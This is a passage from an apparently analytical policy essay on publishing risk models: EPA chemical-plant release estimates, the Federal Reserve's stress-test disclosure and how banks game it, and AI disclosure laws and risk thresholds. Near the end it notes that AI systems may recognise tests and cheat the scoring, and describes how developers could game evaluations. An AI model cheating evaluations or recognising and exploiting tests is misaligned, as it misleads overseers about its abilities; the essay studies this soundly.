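The EPA assessed the benefits by looking at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that factories release in normal operation. Factories that the press had named among the worst polluters went on to cut their emissions significantly more than others. The EPA found the same difference among factories with fairly low emissions, which makes it less likely that the named factories were only recovering from an unusually bad year. This is reasonable evidence that bad publicity leads factories to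 cut emissions, but weaker evidence about worst-case estimates. Neighbours can see from the inventory whether emissions have fallen, whereas a vulnerable zone can shrink merely because the company has switched to a different model, as the agencies pointed out.

Neither assessment quantified its conclusion. The Department of Justice and EPA said they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths each option would prevent or cause. They restricted access mainly because a deliberate release would probably do much more harm than an accidental one, and because publication would create the danger immediately, whereas plants would take time to become safer.

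Both arguments have gaps. The first compares severity but not frequency, and accidents happen every year. If a deliberate release harmed 100 times as many people as a typical accident but was 1,000 times less likely, accidents would still do ten times as much harm overall. The second argument was stronger in 2000 than it is now, because plants have since had a quarter of a century to respond.

### Why a list of sites helps attackers more than an average

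Suppose 100 plants use the same chemical. Ninety of them have 1,000 people within reach of a worst-case release, nine have 20,000, and one has 500,000. The average is 7,700. An attacker who knew only the average and chose a plant at random would expect to endanger 7,700 people. With the full list, the attacker could choose the plant that endangers 500,000, about 65 times as many. The real advantage would be smaller, since an ordinary map shows which plants are near cities.

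The average is also of little use to residents, who need to know about the plant near them. The best argument for the limit of ten plants a month is that a resident needs only one or two entries from the list, while an attacker looking for the worst target wants to compare them all. The limit does not, though, protect a plant that an attacker already has in mind.

Much of the danger therefore comes from collecting the estimates in one place. Many companies had already published some or all of their figures in online summaries, but these varied so much that nobody could easily sort or compare them. An official database would list every plant in the same format, with figures based on the company's own knowledge of the site. This would spare an attacker most of what Bostrom calls the "vast search task".

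One critic pointed out that baseball schedules and stadium capacities would also help a terrorist. The agencies replied that these show only the size of a crowd, while the off-site estimates also describe the area and buildings that a release would affect. Unlike a stadium, a chemical plant can also serve as the weapon.

Estimates for a whole class of plants avoid most of these problems. Center for Effective Government's *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack* (2002) describes an Army study which found that an attack on a plant in a densely populated area could kill or injure up to 2.4 million people, twice as many as earlier government estimates. Congress could use the figure to decide whether plants needed better security, while an attacker would learn only that plants in big cities are the most dangerous, which is easy to guess. The EPA has also published the finding that 90 per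 cent of worst-case distances for toxic releases are six miles or less. It used this finding, which could not help anyone pick a target, to decide who should have a right to information about a plant.

SaferAI's models are also mostly about classes, apart from the sabotage scenarios that name real electricity companies.

Withholding official estimates can also leave the public with less reliable ones. By 2000, some organisations had published their own databases of worst-case scenarios, based on less accurate data. Critics of the rule warned that exaggerated figures might attract terrorists by making an attack look more destructive than it would be.

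### What happened afterwards

No attacker is known to have used the estimates. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the programme, cites a 2021 study that documented 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries worldwide. The study's database records no terrorist attack on such plants in North America since the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines. The EPA also knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive information from the plans to crime.

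The government never put the full estimates online, so the lack of attacks does not show that an online database would have been safe. The restrictions may have worked, or very few terrorists may have wanted to attack a chemical plant.

There is also no known measured effect of the estimates on accidents or plant practices. Some companies apparently cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals to avoid the programme, but that would be an effect of regulation, not of disclosure. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that serious accidents at regulated plants fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The public had only restricted access to the off-site estimates throughout that period, so the fall cannot show what wider access would have done.

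Even accident counts vary by source. The Environmental Justice Health Alliance, which represents people who live near plants, cites a tracker with more than 1,246 chemical incidents since January 2021, or about five a week. That rate is roughly three times the EPA's, but the tracker draws on news reports and is not limited to accidents that plants must report to the EPA.

The evidence about emergency planning is slightly better. The EPA cites a 2020 review and its 2025 update, which found that teaching people about emergencies in advance improves their knowledge and their intention to act. But teaching people what to do is different from leaving a document in a reading room, and people do not always act as they intend. Many of the local committees that are supposed to pass on chemical information may also be inactive. In a 2023 survey, states listed 2,554 as active and about 1,236, a third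 of the total, as inactive or of unknown status.

### The public data tool

After 2000 the EPA also restricted the rest of the plans, which the law did not require. It reversed this on 1 March 2024 with the Public Data Tool, a website that showed each plant's location, chemicals and accident history. The tool left out the off-site estimates, so the recent dispute is over less sensitive information than the one in 2000.

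In January 2025 the American Chemistry Council and other industry groups cited security concerns and asked the EPA to shut the tool down immediately, according to *Trump's E.P.A. To Rewrite Rules Aimed at Averting Chemical Disasters* (2025). The EPA took the website down in April, and a spokesperson said the agency was re-evaluating it, according to Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, a group of residents and campaigners, called for its return in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025), arguing that online access "will save lives". Neither side had data showing that the tool had caused or prevented any harm, and the 13 months it was online were too short to learn much about rare attacks.

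After the website was removed, the information remained available in EDGI's *Risk Management Plans*, a public archive containing plans that the group had copied in late 2024. The coalition added a map of the plants to its incident tracker. According to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, the map also shows how close the plants are to schools and hospitals. The Justice Department had been particularly worried about this kind of information in 2000, although anyone could work out these distances from an ordinary map. An old copy is almost as useful to an attacker as a new one, since plants rarely move. Firefighters and residents need current information more, because they have to know what is in the tanks today.

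The EPA has also repeatedly changed what companies must disclose. In 2017 it ordered them to give information about their chemicals to anyone who asked. It cancelled the requirement in 2019, saying that it had given too little weight to security. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* shows that companies never had to comply with the 2017 version and do not have to comply with the 2024 version until May 2027, so the policy has not yet been tried.

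The EPA's February 2026 proposal would cancel the duty again and make the Public Data Tool a legal requirement instead. This would save companies $12.7 million a year, or about $1,000 per plant. The tool would have no map, and users could search only by county or plant name. The EPA presents these limits as a balance between access and security, but the security benefit looks small because a simple program could search every county in the country. The limits could also stop residents from finding their nearest plant if it is just across the county line.

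The EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently, although it has acknowledged that withholding frequently requested information could break freedom-of-information law. In the same proposal, the EPA notes that the Toxics Release Inventory has made facts about plants and their chemicals easy to find without increasing security risks. The proposal would leave the off-site estimates in the reading rooms, though the EPA concedes that even large states have few reading rooms and that most are far from the communities at risk. According to Mondaq, the EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026.

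## The Federal Reserve's bank stress-test models

In its stress tests, the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, regularly estimates how much money large banks would lose in a severe recession. It uses the results to help determine how much capital each bank must hold. For most of the tests' history, it kept the details of its models secret, partly because it feared that banks would game them. A formula that predicts losses on commercial mortgages is useful to a bank, though not to a terrorist. The Federal Reserve published the details in October 2025, under pressure from a legal challenge by banking groups.

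### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

Congress ordered the tests after the financial crisis of 2007–09. They cover banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, and the largest groups take part every year.

Each test starts with a scenario, which sets out how 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, would change. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo by the Federal Reserve's staff, describes the recession they proposed for 2026. Unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 per cent, while share prices fall by more than half, commercial property prices by 40 per cent and house prices by 29 per cent. The staff stress that this is not a forecast.

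The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how 21 component models turn the scenario into income and losses for each bank over nine quarters. Some models project loan losses, some project trading losses, and others estimate what the bank would earn. Many are regressions, formulas fitted to past data, in which a coefficient might be the rise in credit card losses for each extra percentage point of unemployment. The models assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so a bank cannot pass by promising to stop lending.

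Losses reduce a bank's capital, which here means mainly shareholders' money. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Since 2020 the test has set a "stress capital buffer" for each bank:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 per cent to 8.5 per cent in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3.5-point fall plus the 0.5 per cent for dividends, or 4 per cent. If it has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, it must hold $4 billion of capital on top of the ordinary minimum. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 per cent.

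### How a bank could exploit the models

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it also released some equations, the key variables, and the results for hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks therefore knew much of the models' structure but lacked many of their parameters.

The parameters matter because no model gets every loss rate right. For example, a bank might lend $50 billion to hotels and $50 billion to farms. Both kinds of loan would actually lose 3 per cent in a severe recession, but the official model assigns 4 per cent to hotels and 2 per cent to farms. A bank that knows this can replace its hotel loans with farm loans to reduce its projected losses.

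| Portfolio | Loss in the model | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn hotels, $50bn farms | $3bn | $3bn |
| $100bn farms | $2bn | $3bn |
| $150bn farms | $3bn | $4.5bn |

In the second row, the measured loss has fallen by a third, but the true loss has not changed. In the third row, the bank has kept its original capital and used the more favourable treatment to lend more, so it looks as safe as it did at the start but would lose 50% more.

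A bank can also change its portfolio temporarily. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warns of "window dressing", in which banks adjust their balance sheets to look safer for the test. Barr, a Federal Reserve board member who used to lead its bank supervision, also expects some banks to buy temporary hedges, which are investments that pay out in the official scenario but that a bank could not realistically maintain in a crisis.

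### When every bank follows the same model

The example assumed that hotel and farm loans both lose 3 per cent. If instead one industry's loans lose 6 per cent in each recession and the other's lose nothing, with each industry equally likely to be hit, the expected loss on either is still 3 per cent. But a bank with $50 billion in each loses $3 billion in every recession, whereas a bank with $100 billion in farm loans loses either $6 billion or nothing.

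If ten banks all switch from mixed portfolios to farm loans, together they will lose $60 billion in half of all recessions, whereas with their mixed portfolios they would never have lost more than $30 billion. The danger comes from all ten making the same switch, but each switch looks harmless to a regulator who examines the banks separately, because the expected loss is unchanged.

Heavy reliance on one model, which economists call a "model monoculture", can affect how banks judge risk as well as what they hold. The largest banks must also run their own stress tests, which might show, for example, that farm loans are riskier than the official model suggests. But once a bank can calculate its official result, its own model becomes less useful for managing its capital requirement. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks might then make their models more like the official one or invest less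 in measuring risk independently.

### The harm that secrecy can do

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a bank that cannot predict its result may avoid useful lending. Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their mathematical model, a regulator chooses how much to reveal about its stress test and how hard to make it, and a bank then decides what to invest in. The bank dislikes failing the test, but its interests differ from society's. It games the test when the regulator's stress-test model is revealed, but secrecy can lead it to invest too little in assets that would benefit society.

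Uncertainty about the official model can make a bank cautious. Suppose a programme of loans to small manufacturers would earn a bank $20 million, but the bank thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the loans would make it fail the test, which would cost it $100 million. The expected cost is $30 million, so the bank doesn't lend, even if it would in fact have passed the test with the loans.

If the regulator made the test easy enough to halve the chance of failure, the expected cost would fall to $15 million and the bank would lend. But an easier test also lets weaker banks pass. Leitner and Williams show that although an easier test can solve the underinvestment problem, some disclosure may still be worthwhile, for instance when capital shortfalls are not very costly. Gaming then does less damage, so banks' excessive caution is the bigger problem.

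They also find that disclosure can help when banks have a strong appetite for risk. If the profit in the example were $40 million, the bank would make the loans despite the uncertainty, including any that would fail the model's test. Secrecy would no longer deter it, but it might avoid the failing loans if it knew which ones they were.

Leitner and Williams (2017), an earlier version of the paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also finds that if the regulator can choose the passing standard, full secrecy is a mistake when the regulator is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics. Presumably this is because the regulator cannot tell how much easier the test would have to be.

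The theory supports partial disclosure more clearly than the release of every coefficient. Among relatively simple rules, the best are "cutoff" rules, in which the regulator reveals only whether its assessment falls above or below a threshold. The paper does not establish whether American banks meet the conditions for disclosure. Someone who thinks a bank failure would be disastrous can use the same equations to argue for secrecy.

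In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec makes the more practical argument that secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking how accurate the official models are. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that secret, inaccurate models could cause banks to misallocate resources. In the hotel example, a bank might infer from its results that the regulator treated hotel loans harshly, and respond by cutting its lending to hotels, while no outsider could show that the 4 per cent figure was wrong.

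### When gaming is worth the cost

Gaming also takes effort, and computer scientists have studied how this limits it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which designs a rule for classifying people, and a "Contestant", who can change some of their features before the Jury applies the rule. The Contestant makes a change if the gain from a better classification outweighs the effort. The Jury wants to classify people accurately by their *original* features.

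For example, suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 700. A cosmetic trick raises a score for $10 a point, and approval is worth $500 to an applicant. The trick is then worthwhile for anyone who needs 50 points or fewer, so people with scores as low as 650 can get approved. If the lender anticipates this and raises the cut-off to 750, only people who started with at least 700 will find it worthwhile to reach it. The lender again approves the right people, but some of them now have to spend hundreds of dollars on the trick.

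This solution requires knowing what the trick costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for designing near-optimal rules when costs have a convenient mathematical form. For the general problem, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no method can always find even a locally optimal rule quickly, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

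Suppose the bank with hotel and farm loans saves $100 million a year for each $1 billion reduction in the capital it needs, and that replacing its hotel loans costs $60 million. With the published figures of 4 and 2 per cent, the switch would recover its cost within a year. If the figures were 3.2 and 2.8 per cent, the switch would save only $20 million a year, and the bank might not bother. A published model can therefore be imperfect and still be hard to game, provided that banks would gain little from exploiting its errors compared with the cost of doing so.

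The strategic classification model also fits banks less well because it measures accuracy against their original features, and so assumes that every change is cosmetic. A bank that sells risky loans to pass a stress test may have become safer, which is what the regulator wanted.

### What banks did when the models were partly secret

Researchers have studied whether banks adjust to the tests. The Federal Reserve warns of window dressing, citing a 2020 study by Cornett and colleagues of banks' behaviour around test dates. It also warns that banks could take similar risks, citing, among other sources, a 2019 paper by Bräuning and Fillat on whether stress tests make large banks' portfolios more alike. It does not use either study to estimate how much banks would gain from seeing the full models.

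Such an estimate would be hard to make. The tested banks are the largest, and regulators introduced other capital rules for large banks in the same period. If tested banks became safer than untested ones, any of these rules could be responsible. A brief improvement around the test date is better evidence of window dressing, because permanent rules should have lasting effects. However, the tests used each bank's balance sheet on 31 December, when banks also want their annual accounts to look strong to investors.

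Similar portfolios are just as ambiguous as evidence, because banks face the same interest rates and property prices and might have made similar investments without any test. Even a convincing study of those years would only show what banks did with partial knowledge of the models, and they may do more with full knowledge.

The Federal Reserve proposed moving the stress test's snapshot from December to 30 September. This could help show whether the test or the annual accounts cause the brief improvements in capital ratios seen in December. If the improvements also moved to September, the test would be a much more likely cause.

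### The lawsuit and the proposals of October 2025

In December 2024, the Federal Reserve promised to seek public comment on its stress-test models. Bowman (2025), who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, says in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that it did so to avoid litigation over whether the tests were legal, and regrets that it waited until a lawsuit was inevitable. The challengers included the American Bankers Association, the Ohio Bankers League and the Bank Policy Institute, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025).

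In October 2025 the board voted 6–1 for proposals that would make disclosure permanent. The documents it released contain the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives staff had considered. Under the proposals, the public could also comment each autumn on the next scenario and on any "material" change to the models. A change would be material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by at least 0.1.

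The earlier snapshot date was partly meant to keep banks from gaming the test. The Federal Reserve would publish each draft scenario around 15 October, two weeks after the snapshot and too late for banks to rearrange their assets. The timing does less to keep banks from exploiting the models, since a bank could study this year's coefficients and adjust its assets before next September.

Bowman argued that secrecy had left banks unable to plan, with requirements that changed unreasonably from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal. The staff expected comments from academics and analysts to improve the models, and disclosure to help investors judge each bank's risks. Stephen Miran, another board member, said the test had never faced the rigorous scrutiny that disclosure would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Jerome Powell, then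 the chair, said only that the board was keeping its commitment.

Barr cast the dissenting vote, and one of his objections challenges the expectation that publication will correct errors. He predicts a "one-way ratchet", in which banks complain about assumptions that raise their requirements but not about those that are too generous. In the hotel example, banks would object to the 4 per cent figure, and the regulator would rightly lower it to 3 per cent, but nobody would mention that 2 per cent was too low for farms. The measured loss on the mixed portfolio would then fall from the correct $3 billion to $2.5 billion. The correction would make the total less accurate, although it would also halve the gap between the two rates that makes switching attractive. An academic with no stake in the result might point out the other error, but banks have more money and more reason to read thousands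 of equations.

Barr also expects public comment to delay changes to the models. If the regulator discovered that farm loans lose 3 per cent, correcting the figure would change the projected ratio of a bank with only farm loans by about one percentage point before tax. That is five times the threshold for a material change, so the correction would have to go through public comment, and banks could keep using the favourable figure in the meantime. The Federal Reserve also cannot withdraw the models if disclosure proves to be a mistake, so Barr thought it should have asked the public whether to publish them before it did.

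Barr's best-known figure concerns the accompanying changes to the models, not disclosure itself. He calculated that new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff's table gives almost the same total for these models, 1.1 points. But the staff also replaced the models of bank income, which lowered the ratios by 0.7 points. They expected buffers to fall by only 0.23 points on average, or about $26 billion at Barr's rate of about $115 billion per point.

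The two sides therefore roughly agree on the figures but disagree about whether the offset will last. Barr doubts it will because the new income models rely partly on estimates from the banking industry, which would have a reason to make them more optimistic. Neither figure includes the effect of banks gaming the models. The Federal Reserve concluded that the benefits of disclosure justified its drawbacks, but it did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital, and Barr criticised this omission.

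### The rules in late 2026

FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that in February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep banks' existing buffers through 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) wanted to calculate new buffers from the 2026 test and blamed the comment process for the delay. The delay gives some support to his prediction that the tests would stagnate, but it happened during the first round of comments, and later rounds may not all cause delays.

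The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was again 6–1. The final rules are largely the same as the proposals. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, summarises the main points. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks instead of one, and the one that causes a bank the greater loss will count. That should make it harder for a bank to pass by hedging against one particular shock.

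From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results. By the staff's figures, capital ratios fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points under the old models in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, so averaging would have given 2.1. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially affecting total capital. With averaging, banks gain less from making themselves look safer for a single test, but a bank that has become much riskier will at first see only half the effect on its requirement. Barr dissented again, saying that the rules would significantly weaken the test.

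Public comments led to two new provisions in the final rules, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). This is evidence that outsiders can influence the rules, but not yet that they have made the models more accurate. A real test of accuracy may have to wait until the next recession, when actual losses will show which loans the models got wrong.

In September 2025, Barr had suggested a different solution, separating the stress tests from capital requirements (Banking Dive covered the speech). In Hardt and colleagues' terms, this would reduce the Contestant's gain. A bank would have little reason to rearrange its loans for a test that didn't affect how much capital it needed. But a bad result would also put less pressure on the bank to become safer.

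### Few developers and no agreed model

The timing of the stress tests is the easiest feature to apply to AI. A regulator could require a developer to submit a fixed version of its system before revealing that year's test scenarios. The developer could still prepare for the general method, as banks can, but not for the specific scenarios.

The one-way ratchet could be worse in AI. The staff's sample contained 30 banks, and many economists outside those banks understand loan losses. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they hold most of the detailed evidence about those systems. If a regulator invited comments on an AI risk model, these companies could supply much of the technical criticism, and they would have little reason to report that an estimate was too low. Having so few companies also makes gaming harder to detect, because there may be no similar company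 with unchanged behaviour to compare against.

A monoculture is not yet a serious danger in AI, because no regulator has an agreed quantitative model for developers to copy. It could become one if regulators adopted an early published method because nothing better was available. If SaferAI's models of cyberattacks became the official measure of AI risk, for instance, developers would have a reason to concentrate on preventing cyberattacks and neglect biological weapons. AI regulators would also find such a mistake harder to notice than the Federal Reserve does, because the Federal Reserve has data from real recessions.

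Leitner and Williams's result favours secrecy when the potential harms are severe, as they could be with AI, but it assumes that the regulator already has a model worth protecting. Nobody has shown that an AI risk model predicts harm well enough to justify secrecy, so outside criticism is more valuable at this stage. Developers also have less reason to game a model while no licence or penalty depends on the result. Barr's point about irreversibility still applies, though, because developers will remember a published model if regulators later attach consequences to it. Regulators may then need new parameters or test questions that developers have not seen.

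## Risk assessments published by AI developers

AI developers mostly assess their own systems. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether a system has crossed one. In banking, by contrast, the Federal Reserve designs stress tests and applies them to banks. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on how much of their assessments AI developers must disclose, and to whom.

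### Three sets of disclosure rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

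New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), made the Act closely follow California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or by other means. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* web page.

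| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only authorities receive | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The full Model Report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
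| What developers may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

The EU's Model Report is much more detailed than anything the American laws require. It must contain the developer's risk estimates, with and without safeguards, and all test results relevant to them. The developer must also justify its decision to go ahead and state what would invalidate that justification. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

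The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops a developer from picking flattering examples, but if one transcript in ten showed something worrying, five samples would include none of those transcripts 59 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The American laws have a better rule about redactions than the Code, which does not require developers to mark what they remove from their public summaries. Under the American laws, a developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This advantage is limited, though, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without redacting anything.

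California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Compulsory reports avoid one weakness of the AI Incident Database, which depends on what journalists notice. But the reporting laws cover only extreme events, and a yearly total with no names or details would do little to help a modeller understand how an incident happened.

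### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The law gives no number for likelihood, so developers have to decide for themselves where the line falls between a one-in-a-million chance, which presumably doesn't qualify, and a one-in-ten chance, which presumably does.

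The definition also excludes much of the harm covered by SaferAI's models. It includes cyberattacks only if the AI system acts with "no meaningful human oversight", but in SaferAI's models ransomware gangs direct the attacks themselves. Even without that condition, a thousand attacks costing $2 million each would not count, because no single attack reaches $1 billion.

The oversight condition may be hard to apply. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the people who did the rest provided "meaningful" oversight.

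The law's thresholds also differ greatly from those in the MIT team's expert survey, which defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A developer therefore can't use the survey's probabilities to meet its duties under SB 53.

The Code calls for estimates of both probability and severity but accepts them in words, with "moderate" as one example of an acceptable risk score. It also requires "state of the art" methods, which its glossary defines as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. A developer cannot determine from this definition whether a model like SaferAI's qualifies.

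### Why most thresholds are in words

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the thresholds for cyberattacks that eight developers had published by January 2026. Google's threshold, for example, was "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A reader would have to know what Google meant by "sufficient", "high impact" and "severe" to tell whether a system had crossed this threshold.

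The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why developers prefer thresholds of this kind. It distinguishes four types of threshold. The example risk threshold below is invented.

| Type | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ operations in training (SB 53) | More computing power does not always mean more risk |
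| Capability | Google's threshold above | Tests may not measure the abilities that matter most for risk |
| Outcome | AI breaks into a well-protected company network by itself (Meta) | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | A 2 per cent yearly chance of an attack that costs $1 billion | Future risks are too uncertain to estimate reliably |

The Forum's members write these thresholds, so they have an interest in flexible wording. But their argument has merit, because a company can test within a week whether its system can exploit a known software flaw, while no test can measure the yearly probability of an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage.

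The Berkeley researchers object that words such as "meaningful" and "material" let the threshold shift as AI improves. The Forum also concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, which makes companies hard to compare. Both see the problem, but the Forum hopes to solve it by agreeing on definitions and the Berkeley researchers by using probabilities.

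The researchers also object to the baseline in many frameworks, which measure how much a new system adds to the risk from AI that is already available. If a developer accepts increases of 20 per cent, and five systems in a row each add that much to the risk from the last, the developer will approve them all, and the risk will be about 2.5 times as high as it was at the start. Comparing every system with a world without AI, as SaferAI does, would reveal the total increase.

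A few developers have used numbers to define risks. Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert to break into critical infrastructure or discover a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Meta's threshold included the ability to find flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. None of these figures is a probability. Magic also considers whether a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but it doesn't quantify that chance.

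### A threshold written as a probability

The Berkeley researchers propose defining thresholds with a Bayesian network, a kind of diagram they also sketched for phishing. They would break a threshold into elements, such as the attacker's skill or the AI's ability to find new flaws, and then break each element into variables that someone can measure or estimate. Each variable becomes a node with a few possible states. The final node represents the threshold and might have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

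An invented example with three nodes shows how this would work. The first node is whether an AI system can write expert-level malware, and experts put the probability at 30 per cent. The second is the system's result on a malware test. Nine in ten expert-level systems pass the test, but so does one in ten of the others. The last node is whether a billion-dollar attack happens within a year. Its probability is 10 per cent if the system is expert-level and 1 per cent if not. Before the test, the estimated risk is:

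0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

If the system passes, the probability that it is expert-level rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent, and the risk rises to 8.1 per cent. If it fails, that probability falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.63), or about 5 per cent, and the risk falls to 1.4 per cent. With a risk threshold of 2 per cent, the developer could release the system only if it failed the test.

A real network would have many more nodes, and the researchers expect early ones to cover only a few thresholds each. The researchers would combine expert estimates with data by treating an expert's confidence as a sample size. An estimate from a confident expert might count as 50 observations and one from a hesitant expert as five, so real data would quickly outweigh the second estimate. A working network could also provide information that a threshold stated in words can't, such as which ability would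 bring a system closest to the threshold if it improved unexpectedly.

The researchers recommend Bayesian networks partly because analysts have used them where data are scarce, for instance to study ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants. Unlike ships, however, the subjects of an AI risk assessment may try to obtain a better score. The researchers also treat Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative that usually needs historical data, although SaferAI combined it with a Bayesian network and took many of its inputs from experts.

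Validation is the weakest part of the proposal, as the researchers largely accept. They suggest several checks, such as whether the network's structure matches the known stages of an attack and whether its results agree with those of "red teams", testers who play attackers. But they also list red-team results among the network's inputs, so agreement with those same results would prove little. A better check on their list is whether the network can predict new incidents from earlier data. They suggest testing this on the espionage campaign and on a case in which a criminal with few technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Two incidents are far too few to show whether a figure such as 1.4 per cent is accurate.

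Even an accurate network would not justify the choice of 2 per cent as the threshold. The researchers say that defining intolerable risk is a societal challenge, not a statistical one. They point out that most of the people who bear the risk of cyberattacks do not decide how much of it to accept.

### Ways to game a public model

A bank that knows the Federal Reserve's formula can look for assets whose risk the formula underestimates. An AI developer that knew the invented network above could more simply make the test harder to pass, because it runs the test itself. The network assumes that nine in ten expert-level systems pass. Suppose the developer gives its system such poor tools and so little time that only half of expert-level systems would pass under the same conditions. A failure would then be much weaker evidence that the system is below expert level. The correct estimate after a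 failure would be 2.7 per cent, which is above the threshold, but anyone using the published network would still get 1.4 per cent.

Test settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, can greatly affect the reported success rate. If a system has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt, a developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 89 per cent, which is usually closer to what a patient criminal would achieve.

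The scoring rules also leave room for choice. AI systems may recognise that they are being tested or exploit the scoring procedure, and someone then has to decide how to count the result. If a system solves 50 of 100 tasks legitimately, passes 15 by cheating and fails 35, its score could be 50% or 65%, depending on whether the 15 count as passes.

| Treatment of the 15 cheated tasks | Success rate |
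|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 65% |
| Leave them out | 59% |
| Count them as failures | 50% |

The same choice would affect METR's time horizons, since they also depend on success rates. None of the three treatments is obviously right. A system that cheated did not show the skill the task was meant to measure, but tricking the scorer may itself be a worrying ability. If a threshold were 60 per cent, a developer could stay below it by leaving out the cheated tasks, and could give a respectable reason for doing so.

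A developer could also exploit the timing of an assessment by testing a system shortly before improving it. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must allow a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a system's full abilities. They must also finish a new assessment before they release a change that would seriously undermine the old one.

### What is documented

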